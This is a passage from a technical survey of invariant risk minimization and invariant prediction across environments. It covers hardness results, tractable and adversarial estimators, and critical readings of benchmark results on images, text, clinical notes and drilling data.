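The proof also shows that approximate answers, which would often be good enough, can be hard to compute. The coefficients in the construction are all 0 or 1, so rounding an estimate that is off by less than ½ in each one reveals the subset. With a more elaborate construction, Gu and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $d^{-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The error here is the mean squared difference from the predictions of the nearest non-trivial invariant solution.

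This rules out any general guarantee that the error falls like $d/n$ with $n$ examples, or even like $(d/n)^{0.01}$. In sparse regression, finding the best small subset of inputs is also NP-hard in general, but a fast method, the lasso, still predicts well and improves with more data. For invariant prediction, Gu and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a small constant error, the case $\varepsilon = 0$.

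### A tractable estimator

The same paper proposes an estimator that is fast when the causes of the label have a simple enough structure. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\right] + \lambda \sum_{j} w_q(j)\,|\beta_j|,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and each input has an average variance of 1. The weight $w_q(j)$ measures how unstable input $j$ is. To compute it, the method takes every subset of at most $q$ inputs that includes $j$, fits it to each environment and to the pooled data, and measures the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions. The smallest difference is the weight. With 100 inputs there are 5,050 subsets to fit for $q = 2$, but about 19 trillion for $q = 10$.

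The extra condition is that every true cause belongs to some subset of at most $q$ inputs whose regression coefficients are the same in all environments. True causes then have a weight of zero, and spurious inputs have positive weights provided that the environments differ enough to identify the causes. For $q = 1$, the condition holds if the causes are uncorrelated with each other. If the label is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and the two causes (each with variance 1) have a correlation of 0.2 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, the coefficient from regressing the label on $X_1$ alone changes from 1.2 to 1.6. The method then needs $q = 2$, or it would penalise a true cause.

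When the condition holds, raising $\lambda$ moves the estimate continuously from pooled least squares to the causal solution, and the estimate reaches that solution exactly at a finite $\lambda$. In an example from the paper, $X_1$ causes $Y$ with a coefficient of 1, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are effects of $Y$. The coefficient of $Y$ is 2/3 for both effects in the first environment, and 0.5 for $X_2$ and 0.25 for $X_3$ in the second. The table shows how the exact solution for $q = 1$ changes with $\lambda$. Its last two columns give the risk, calculated from the same model, in two new environments where both effects have a coefficient of 0.25 or −0.5.

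| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Weight on $X_3$ | Risk, effects weaker | Risk, effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.21 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The causal solution is the safest, but a compromise does slightly better if the spurious relations only weaken. The earlier linear example also satisfies the condition with $q = 1$, because it has a single cause. In that example, the estimator returns exactly $(1, 0)$ once $\lambda$ reaches about 44, whereas IRMv1 leaves some weight on $X_2$ at every finite $\lambda$.

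Gu and colleagues tested the estimator with $q = 2$ on share prices and climate records. In the worst of four later periods, it explained 13.1% and 4.8% of the variance in the daily returns of two property companies. Only one of the eight results for rival methods was above zero. On four climate variables, the estimator's error was 2.5% to 3.4% below that of the best rival. Gu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by prediction error in a separate period, so these tests measure robustness, not recovery of the causes.

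### A barrier that rests on an assumed hard task

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study invariant directions instead of subsets of inputs. They start by assuming that a fast program can generate pairs $(Z, Y)$, where $Z$ is a long vector and the label $Y$ depends on it only through $v^\top Z$, for a hidden direction $v$ with few non-zero entries. They also assume that a moderate amount of data determines $v$, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a rough approximation to it.

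The motivation for this assumption is the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe this is hard, but Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow from known results about planted cliques. The simplest candidate for such a task, in which the covariance of $Z$ with $Y$ is proportional to $v$, fails because averaging the products of $Z$ and $Y$ reveals $v$.

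Given such a generator, the multi-environment problem takes three steps to build:

1. In each environment, draw fresh pairs $(Z, Y)$.
2. Add one spurious input $W = \mu^e Y + \text{noise}$, where $\mu^e$ differs between environments.
3. Give the learner $Z$, $W$, $Y$ and the environment labels, but not $v$.

The invariant direction is $(v, 0)$, which ignores $W$. Exhaustive search covers all directions with a fine grid and scores each grid point. The score rewards predictive power and penalises any change between environments in the direction's covariance with the label. A polynomial number of samples is enough to make all the scores accurate, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A polynomial-time algorithm that came close to $(v, 0)$ would reveal $v$, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for this result.

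A learner can identify the spurious input $W$ immediately, because its covariance with the label changes between environments while that of every entry of $Z$ stays the same. The hard part is finding $v$, which would be just as hard with a single environment. In the 3SAT construction, by contrast, each environment is an ordinary regression problem, and the difficulty comes entirely from making the two environments agree.

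### The separation parameter

Zhou and colleagues also ask how much data recovery needs when computing time is unlimited. They measure how much the environments differ by a separation parameter $\gamma$. Let $\mu_{e,j}(x)$ be the mean of spurious feature $j$ in environment $e$ when the invariant features equal $x$. Then

$$\gamma = \left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_j \left(\max_e \mu_{e,j}(x) - \min_e \mu_{e,j}(x)\right)^2\right]\right)^{1/2}.$$

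For example, if one spurious feature has a mean of 0 in one environment and 0.5 in another for every $x$, and no other feature changes more, $\gamma$ is 0.5.

The sample threshold applies to a linear Gaussian model with $k$ invariant dimensions out of $d$, where each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise and the multiple changes between environments. The critical number of samples per environment is

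$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

The numerator is the number of free parameters that specify a $k$-dimensional subspace, and halving $\gamma$ quadruples $n^*$. With fewer than $n^*/2$ samples, every estimator's worst-case error is at least a constant. With more than $2n^*$, some estimator's squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

A large $\gamma$ is not sufficient, because it may reflect change in only one spurious feature. The theorem also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments. With 20 inputs and 4 invariant dimensions, that is 17.

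### What the experiments test

The synthetic tests used 20 inputs, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments, so they do not meet that requirement. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant inputs identified from 20% (the same as picking four at random) to 100%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased that share from 70% to 100%.

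These tests do not use the hard construction, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. There are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 inputs out of 20, so a computer can easily check them all. The experiment shows that searches that use less computation waste data, but it is not evidence of a computational barrier.

The real-data tests compared training sets with low and high diversity on Colored MNIST, CelebA (hair colour as the label, gender as the spurious feature) and Waterbirds (bird type as the label, background as the spurious feature). The table gives accuracy (%) on the worst-performing group.

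| Dataset | ERM, low | ERM, high | IRM, low | IRM, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54 | 76 | 61 | 84 |
| CelebA | 76 | 89 | 82 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 84 | 74 | 86 |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant reducing the spurious bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0. This removes most of the benefit of using the spurious feature, and ERM gained more than IRM. In the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST, $\gamma$ was 0, so colour was equally reliable in all training environments. Differences in how colour relates to the label therefore cannot explain IRM's seven-point lead over ERM there.

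The gap between IRM and a greyscale model on Colored MNIST fell from 10 points with 500 images to 2 points with 2,000. But ERM's gap also fell, from 13 points to 3, so this could be the usual benefit of more data.

### Why easy cases stay easy

NP-hardness concerns how worst-case computation time grows with the number of inputs. The linear example has only two inputs, so checking all three non-empty subsets is quick. The example also shows that $\gamma$ misses some useful differences between environments. Given $X_1$, the mean of $X_2$ is $X_1$ in both environments, so $\gamma$ is zero, but the IRM constraint rules out $X_2$ because the noise levels differ. Zhou and colleagues' proof that recovery is impossible without separation applies only to their own model, where the label noise is constant.

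The theorems about environments in general position show that enough environments leave only one useful invariant predictor, but they assume a solver that can find it. Finding it can take a very long time even when it is the only solution.

The 3SAT result also depends on having to keep or drop each input whole. IRM allows any linear combination of inputs, so the scalar constraint for two environments becomes two quadratic equations in $d$ unknowns. With three or more inputs, these equations generally have non-trivial solutions, including in the 3SAT construction with two or more clauses, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether a non-trivial solution exists is therefore not the hard part of IRM with free linear features, and the theorem does not establish how hard it is to find the solution with the lowest risk.

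A worst-case proof also does not show that any particular benchmark is hard. Nobody has shown that hospital records or coloured digits encode difficult logic problems. Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make recovery manageable, such as when the spurious features' correlation with the label visibly changes but the invariant features' correlation does not. They suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds approximately fit this description. If a method fails on one of these datasets, the cause is more likely to be the objective, the data or the training than NP-hardness.

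### An adversary that tests the predictor

An earlier method takes the opposite approach to the tractable estimator, with a strong statistical guarantee but no guarantee that training will find the solution. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, train a predictor $g$ against one adversary $f^e$ per environment:

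$$\min_g \max_{f^e} \; \sum_e R^e(g) + \lambda \sum_e \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - g(X^e))\,f^e(X^e) - \tfrac{1}{2} f^e(X^e)^2\right].$$

Each adversary is fitted to the predictor's errors using only the inputs that $g$ uses. If it can be any function of those inputs, the best adversary is the label's true conditional mean minus $g$. The penalty is then half the mean square of that difference, summed over environments. It is zero only if $g$ is the best predictor from its own inputs in every environment, so this is a full invariance test and not the weaker scalar one.

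In the linear example, the predictor $X_1$ has no penalty because its errors are unrelated to $X_1$. Adding a tiny multiple of $X_2$ lets the adversaries use $X_2$ as well, and the penalty jumps from 0 to about 14. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,500, the exact minimum is the causal predictor, which puts no weight on $X_2$.

The jump makes exact recovery possible, but it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Gu and colleagues therefore replace the choice of inputs with random switches, approximate them smoothly with the Gumbel trick, and make them sharper as training proceeds. The predictor and the adversaries take gradient steps in turn.

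Their theory shows that two environments can be enough and that, with neural networks, the error falls as fast as if the learner had known the right inputs from the start. This guarantee covers only the global minimum of the objective. Gu and colleagues (2025) say the gradient method performs well in practice but has no theoretical guarantee of reaching that minimum. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time optimiser can reach it in every case.

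### Gradient descent that alternates between environments

Ordinary training sometimes favours the invariant solution without any penalty. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) show this for multi-environment matrix sensing, where a model reconstructs a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. Part of the matrix is the same in every environment, and a spurious part varies strongly. They prove that large-step stochastic gradient descent on one environment at a time learns the invariant part and suppresses the spurious one. Training on pooled data learns both parts.

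A single matrix entry shows the mechanism. Let the model represent the entry as $u^2$, with loss $\frac{1}{4}(u^2 - a_e)^2$, where $a_e$ is the correct value in environment $e$. While $u$ is small, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies it by about $1 + \eta a_e$. Suppose an invariant entry is 1 in both environments, and a spurious one is 3 in the first and −1 in the second, so both average 1. With $\eta = 0.8$, taking one step in each environment multiplies $u$ by $1.8 \times 1.8 = 3.24$ for the invariant entry but by $3.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ for the spurious one. With repeated alternation, the invariant entry grows until $u^2$ is 1, and the spurious one shrinks towards 0. On pooled data, $u$ would initially grow by a factor of about 1.8 per step for both entries.

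The effect depends on the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor for the spurious entry is $1.3 \times 0.9 = 1.17$, so it grows too. The spurious entry shrinks only if $\eta$ is above 2/3, but a value above 1 would stop the invariant entry from settling. The spurious signal must also change sign. If its values were 1.2 and 0.8, every step would increase the spurious entry, whatever the step size.

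## Results on benchmarks and real data

Some tests of invariant learning compare the trained model with a known intended solution. These can show whether a method recovered the invariant predictor, but they need artificial data or an artificial shortcut. Other tests only measure the model's accuracy in an environment left out of training. These can use real data, such as photographs, clinical notes or drilling records, but a model can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to invariance.

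### Linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) introduces three small problems of the first kind. Each has five invariant inputs, five spurious inputs and, by default, three environments with 10,000 training examples each. The researchers shuffle the spurious inputs across the test examples, so a model that relies on those inputs makes more errors.

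- **Example 1** is a regression with causes and effects of the label, much like the original linear example.
- **Example 2** imitates the cows and camels. The animal inputs determine the label exactly, but they are a hundred times smaller than the background inputs, which match the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of examples.
- **Example 3** has two classes whose invariant inputs differ slightly, in the same way everywhere. Their spurious inputs differ a lot, in a direction that each environment draws at random.

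Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed rotation mixes all the inputs. Besides ERM, IRMv1 and IGA, Aubin and colleagues tested ANDMask, which updates the model only in directions where most environments' gradients have the same sign. The "Oracle" is ERM trained on data whose spurious inputs have been shuffled. The table gives the test error averaged over the three environments, as squared error for Example 1 and as a percentage for the others.

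| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | ANDMask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Example 1, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Example 2 | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Example 2, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Example 3, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

IRMv1 comes close to the Oracle only on Example 1. On Example 2, its errors in the three environments are 43%, 50% and 42%, the same as those of a classifier that uses only the background. In the first environment, for instance, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass. After shuffling, such a classifier is wrong on $0.3 \times 0.68 + 0.7 \times 0.32 = 43\%$ of examples. IRMv1 therefore seems to use the spurious feature instead of the invariant one.

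Aubin and colleagues explain that the animal inputs have small values and so need large weights, which gradient descent struggles to reach and most regularisation discourages. With more inputs, the background alone is also more likely to fit the training set perfectly, and a penalty based on training error may then fail to rule it out. Adding environments did not help IRMv1 outperform ERM here.

Example 3 behaves differently because it is hard when there are too few environments. With three environments and five spurious inputs, one combination of the spurious inputs can separate the classes in all three. IRMv1 and ANDMask approached the best possible error at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious inputs, which fits the linear threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With only three environments, adding spurious inputs made every method worse. On Example 1, extra spurious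 inputs did not affect IRMv1 or ANDMask, but IGA failed with even one.

Scrambling did not hurt IRMv1, but ANDMask failed on the scrambled Example 3 even with more environments. ANDMask compares signs one weight at a time, and after the rotation every weight affects both kinds of feature.

Under the printed formulas for Example 3, even a perfect invariant classifier would have an error of about 24%, so the experiments probably used less noise than stated. Wang and colleagues reused the classification problems with two to ten environments, but noted that Example 3 cannot properly test ISR-Cov, their covariance-based method, because the example does not meet the method's assumptions.

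### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings to choose, and for IRMv1 the penalty weight $\lambda$ can decide the result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They built DomainBed, a test bed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three selection rules. The usual three are:

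1. Hold back part of the data from each training environment, and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on it.
2. Leave out one training environment at a time, train on the rest, and choose the setting with the highest average accuracy on the environments left out.
3. Choose the setting with the highest accuracy in the test environment.

On Colored MNIST, the first rule selects a $\lambda$ too small to stop the classifier from using colour, which makes IRMv1 nearly the same as ERM. This happens because a classifier that follows colour is right for 85% of the held-back images, while one that uses only shape can reach 75%. More validation data would only make the rule more likely to select such a $\lambda$.

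Leaving out an environment helps only if the shortcut fails there. In the usual version of Colored MNIST, colour still predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time in whichever training environment is left out. Leaving one out also means training on a single environment, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

The third rule can find a suitable $\lambda$, but it uses labels from the environment that the model should not have seen. A good score then shows that one of the settings tried works in that environment, but not that anyone could have identified it beforehand. The rule can also favour a model that uses colour in reverse, as the ensemble game's network did.

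Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all their datasets. Differences in implementation can be larger than differences between methods. On Terra Incognita, where the environments are four camera locations, *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists average accuracies of 53.0% for ERM and 50.5% for IRM, a gap of 2.5 points. Its own reproduction of ERM reached 48.6%, which is 4.4 points below the listed ERM figure.

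*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, including some in text. It also describes a 2021 study by Dranker and co-authors on predicting whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM was of little use when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

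### Whether a benchmark rewards invariance

An invariant predictor can score higher than one that uses a shortcut only if the shortcut predicts poorly enough in the test environment. On Colored MNIST, a colour rule has an accuracy of $1-\beta$ and a shape rule at most 75%, so the shape rule is more accurate only when $\beta$ is above 0.25. If the test environment had $\beta = 0.15$, the benchmark would rank a classifier that relies on colour above one that relies on shape, even though colour's relation to the label had changed.

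Averaging over test environments can hide the cases that matter. Suppose each of the three Colored MNIST environments ($\beta = 0.1$, $0.2$ and $0.9$) serves as the test environment in turn. When the $\beta = 0.9$ environment is used for training, colour predicts the label correctly only 45% or 50% of the time in the pooled data. An ideal ERM classifier then follows shape and scores 75%, like the intended predictor. It fails only when $\beta = 0.9$ is the test environment, where it scores 10%. Its average is 53%, and two of the three tests do not distinguish the methods.

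*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding an environment where colour was reversed 80% of the time brought the baselines' worst accuracy much closer to their median, while adding one where colour still predicted the label in the usual direction left a large gap between them.

On many natural datasets, models with higher accuracy in training environments also have higher accuracy in other environments, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If the pattern holds across the models being compared, a method that loses training accuracy by removing a feature will usually lose test accuracy too. A poor score for IRM on such a benchmark may mean that the shift did not break any important shortcut, so the score is weak evidence about the quality of the solver.

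Many networks start from pretrained weights, so they may also have already seen data like that in the held-out environment. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examines this for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. The researchers trained CLIP models on subsets of similar data that contained either only natural images or only renditions, such as drawings. Models trained on one kind generalised to the other about as poorly as models trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection. A good result on sketches can therefore come from sketches in the pretraining data, whether or not the later training found an invariant feature.

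### Recent results on images

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compare ERM and IRM on image datasets with known shortcuts. Spawrious contains synthetic pictures of dogs. The task is to recognise the breed, and the background is the spurious feature. The table lists average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group. A group is one combination of label and spurious feature.

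| Dataset | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 / 25.1 | 65.1 / 64.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 / 23.7 | 89.2 / 84.4 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 / 84.1 | 93.0 / 86.2 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 / 54.9 | 64.7 / 35.2 |

The gains on the first two datasets are large, but ERM took random batches from the training data, while IRM sampled equally from each environment. For Waterbirds, Medina and colleagues had built environments with different mixes of groups, so equal sampling could reduce reliance on the shortcut even without a penalty. Their ERM result is also unusually weak, since Zhou and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 68% and 84% for ERM on versions of the same dataset.

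On the hard Spawrious task, IRM's average accuracy was almost 13 points lower than ERM's. Three methods that match feature distributions across environments used the same sampling as IRM and stayed within one point of ERM, so the sampling is unlikely to explain IRM's lower accuracy. The comparison does not show whether the cause is the penalty, its tuning or the optimiser.

### Planted shortcuts in text

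*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* gives IRMv1 its clearest recent success. The researchers trained a linear classifier on features from DistilBERT, whose own weights stayed fixed. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text, matching the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
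- **Selection:** they inserted no words, but chose texts so that an existing property, such as length or star rating, went with the label.

In the test environment, they reversed the shortcut. The table gives test accuracy (%) for ERM, then IRMv1.

| Shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
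| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRMv1 does better in all nine cases when the test data differ from the training data, but scores 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. Even small differences in the shortcut's strength between the training environments were often enough for IRMv1 to do better, and larger differences helped more. The fixed encoder also prevents the memorisation that can make IRMv1 fail, because a two-class head has only about 770 weights for at least 70,000 training texts.

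The researchers chose $\lambda$ by the third selection rule. They tried 50, 75, 100 and 125, and settled on 100 because its accuracy under the reversed shortcut was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 combinations. Under confounding, ERM beat IRM at every $\lambda$ on all three datasets and at all four levels of label noise, by one to three points over the best IRM result. This contradicts the researchers' statement that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM in this search. These figures average over two strengths of the shortcut, so IRM's advantage under confounding in the main results may depend on how strong the shortcut is. For label-generated words on AG News without label noise, ERM also beat IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$, by 80.7% to 73.3%.

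One of two further experiments with less artificial cues used Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies in which gender correlates with profession. The correlation occurs naturally, but the researchers set its strength and reversed it for testing by resampling the biographies. Gender matched the usual one for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in testing. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the training labels. Over ten pairs of professions, mean test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, IRMv1 reached only 47.1%, about chance.

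The other experiment replaced some actors' names in film reviews, usually inserting Morgan Freeman's name in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The researchers then tested on three versions of the same reviews, with no inserted name, a name that matched the label, or a name that contradicted it. Comparing results across the three versions isolates the effect of the shortcut, which a single accuracy figure does not.

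| Method | Original (%) | Name agrees (%) | Name misleads (%) | All tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 | 73.9 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 | 70.4 |

IRMv1 with $\lambda = 10$ had the highest overall accuracy, 74.5%, but its accuracy was 14.6 points lower on reviews with a misleading name than on the original reviews. With $\lambda = 100$, the drop was 4.9 points. Selecting on test accuracy would therefore pick the model that relies more on the names.

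Even the 4.9-point figure is misleading, because it averages a 14.8-point loss on negative reviews and a 5.1-point gain on positive ones. For positive reviews, the heavier penalty had reversed how the model used the name.

### Clinical notes from different sources

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies provenance shift, where the relation between a text's source and its label changes after training. For instance, a hospital might first supply notes selected because they mention drug abuse, and later supply ordinary notes. The researchers sampled real texts for training so that 20% were positive in one source and 80% in the other, then reversed these shares in the test set. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated it with five random seeds. The table gives worst-group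 accuracy after the reversal.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

IRM's lead over ERM is never larger than the standard deviation of ERM's results. Downsampling does better by discarding texts until source and label are unrelated in the training set. It needs only the source labels that IRM also uses.

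A better solver might not close this gap, because the IRM constraint itself is a poor match for the problem. Suppose a phrase occurs in 80% of positive notes and 20% of negative ones at both sites. Where 20% of notes are positive, a note with the phrase is positive with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5.$$

Where 80% are positive, the same calculation gives 0.94. No single head is optimal at both sites, so IRM would reject a phrase even if its frequency within each class is the same at every site. Tan and colleagues aim to make the model's output independent of the source given the label, which is closer to Huh and Baidya's condition than to IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* avoids this conflict in its film-plot task, where genre shapes the text, by keeping class proportions constant.

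During training, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the reversed data never came close to its accuracy on data like the training set, so early stopping would also have left a large gap, even with the stopping point chosen on the test set. Accuracy on data like the training set predicted accuracy after the shift poorly. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, explaining 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three datasets.

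### Drilling in new wells

In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) used drilling data with no deliberately added shortcut. They predicted how severely a drill bit alternates between sticking and spinning from one minute of surface measurements. They trained on six wells and tested on three from other fields. They measured error as a distance between the predicted and true curves that allows for small shifts in time.

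| Test well | Baseline | IRM | Adversarial method | Baseline, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRM reduced the error on wells not used in training by about 8% on average, which is a useful gain. The adversarial method, which trains features that do not reveal which well the data came from, did slightly better. Where labelled data from the first 10% of the test well are available, fine-tuning the baseline on them helped at least as much as IRM (last column).

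The comparison does not isolate the effect of the invariance penalty. The IRM network has several fully connected layers that the baseline lacks, and Yahia and colleagues chose the depth and regularisation of the shared part to suit the adversarial method. They tried five values of $\lambda$ for IRM and selected 1. Training the IRM network with $\lambda = 0$ would have shown how much of the gain came from the penalty. The results are averages over five runs, reported without standard deviations. No one knows which surface measurements an invariant predictor should use, so the lower error is evidence of better prediction but not of invariance.

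### What held-out accuracy can establish

If a model's accuracy collapses when the researcher reverses a known shortcut, and a model without access to the shortcut does well on the same data, the first model relied on the shortcut. A high score is weaker evidence that a model ignores the shortcut, because the score may come from a test environment that happens to suit the model, from pretraining, or from settings chosen with the test labels. The score also reflects everything the model uses, so it cannot show that the model doesn't use one specific feature.

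Calibration tests the invariance condition more directly. Perfect calibration in every environment implies that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$ is the same in all of them. The reverse is not true, because a model that is equally overconfident in every environment is still invariant. The relevant measure is therefore how much the calibration curve changes between environments. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* uses calibration to evaluate IRM methods.

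In the two-bit example, the intended predictor and the bad one are equally accurate but differ in calibration. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability each predictor assigns to its answer and the share of answers with that probability that are correct.

| Environment | Intended predictor | Bad predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0 | 4.0 |
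| Test, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0 | 36.5 |

The gaps in the training environments are so small that they could be mistaken for sampling noise in a modest dataset, so calibration is most informative where the shortcut changes a lot. Calibration also doesn't measure whether a predictor is useful. As Yoshida and Slavakis note, even random guessing satisfies the invariance condition. In the ear-tag example, the tag rule is perfectly calibrated even in the country without tags, where it is useless.
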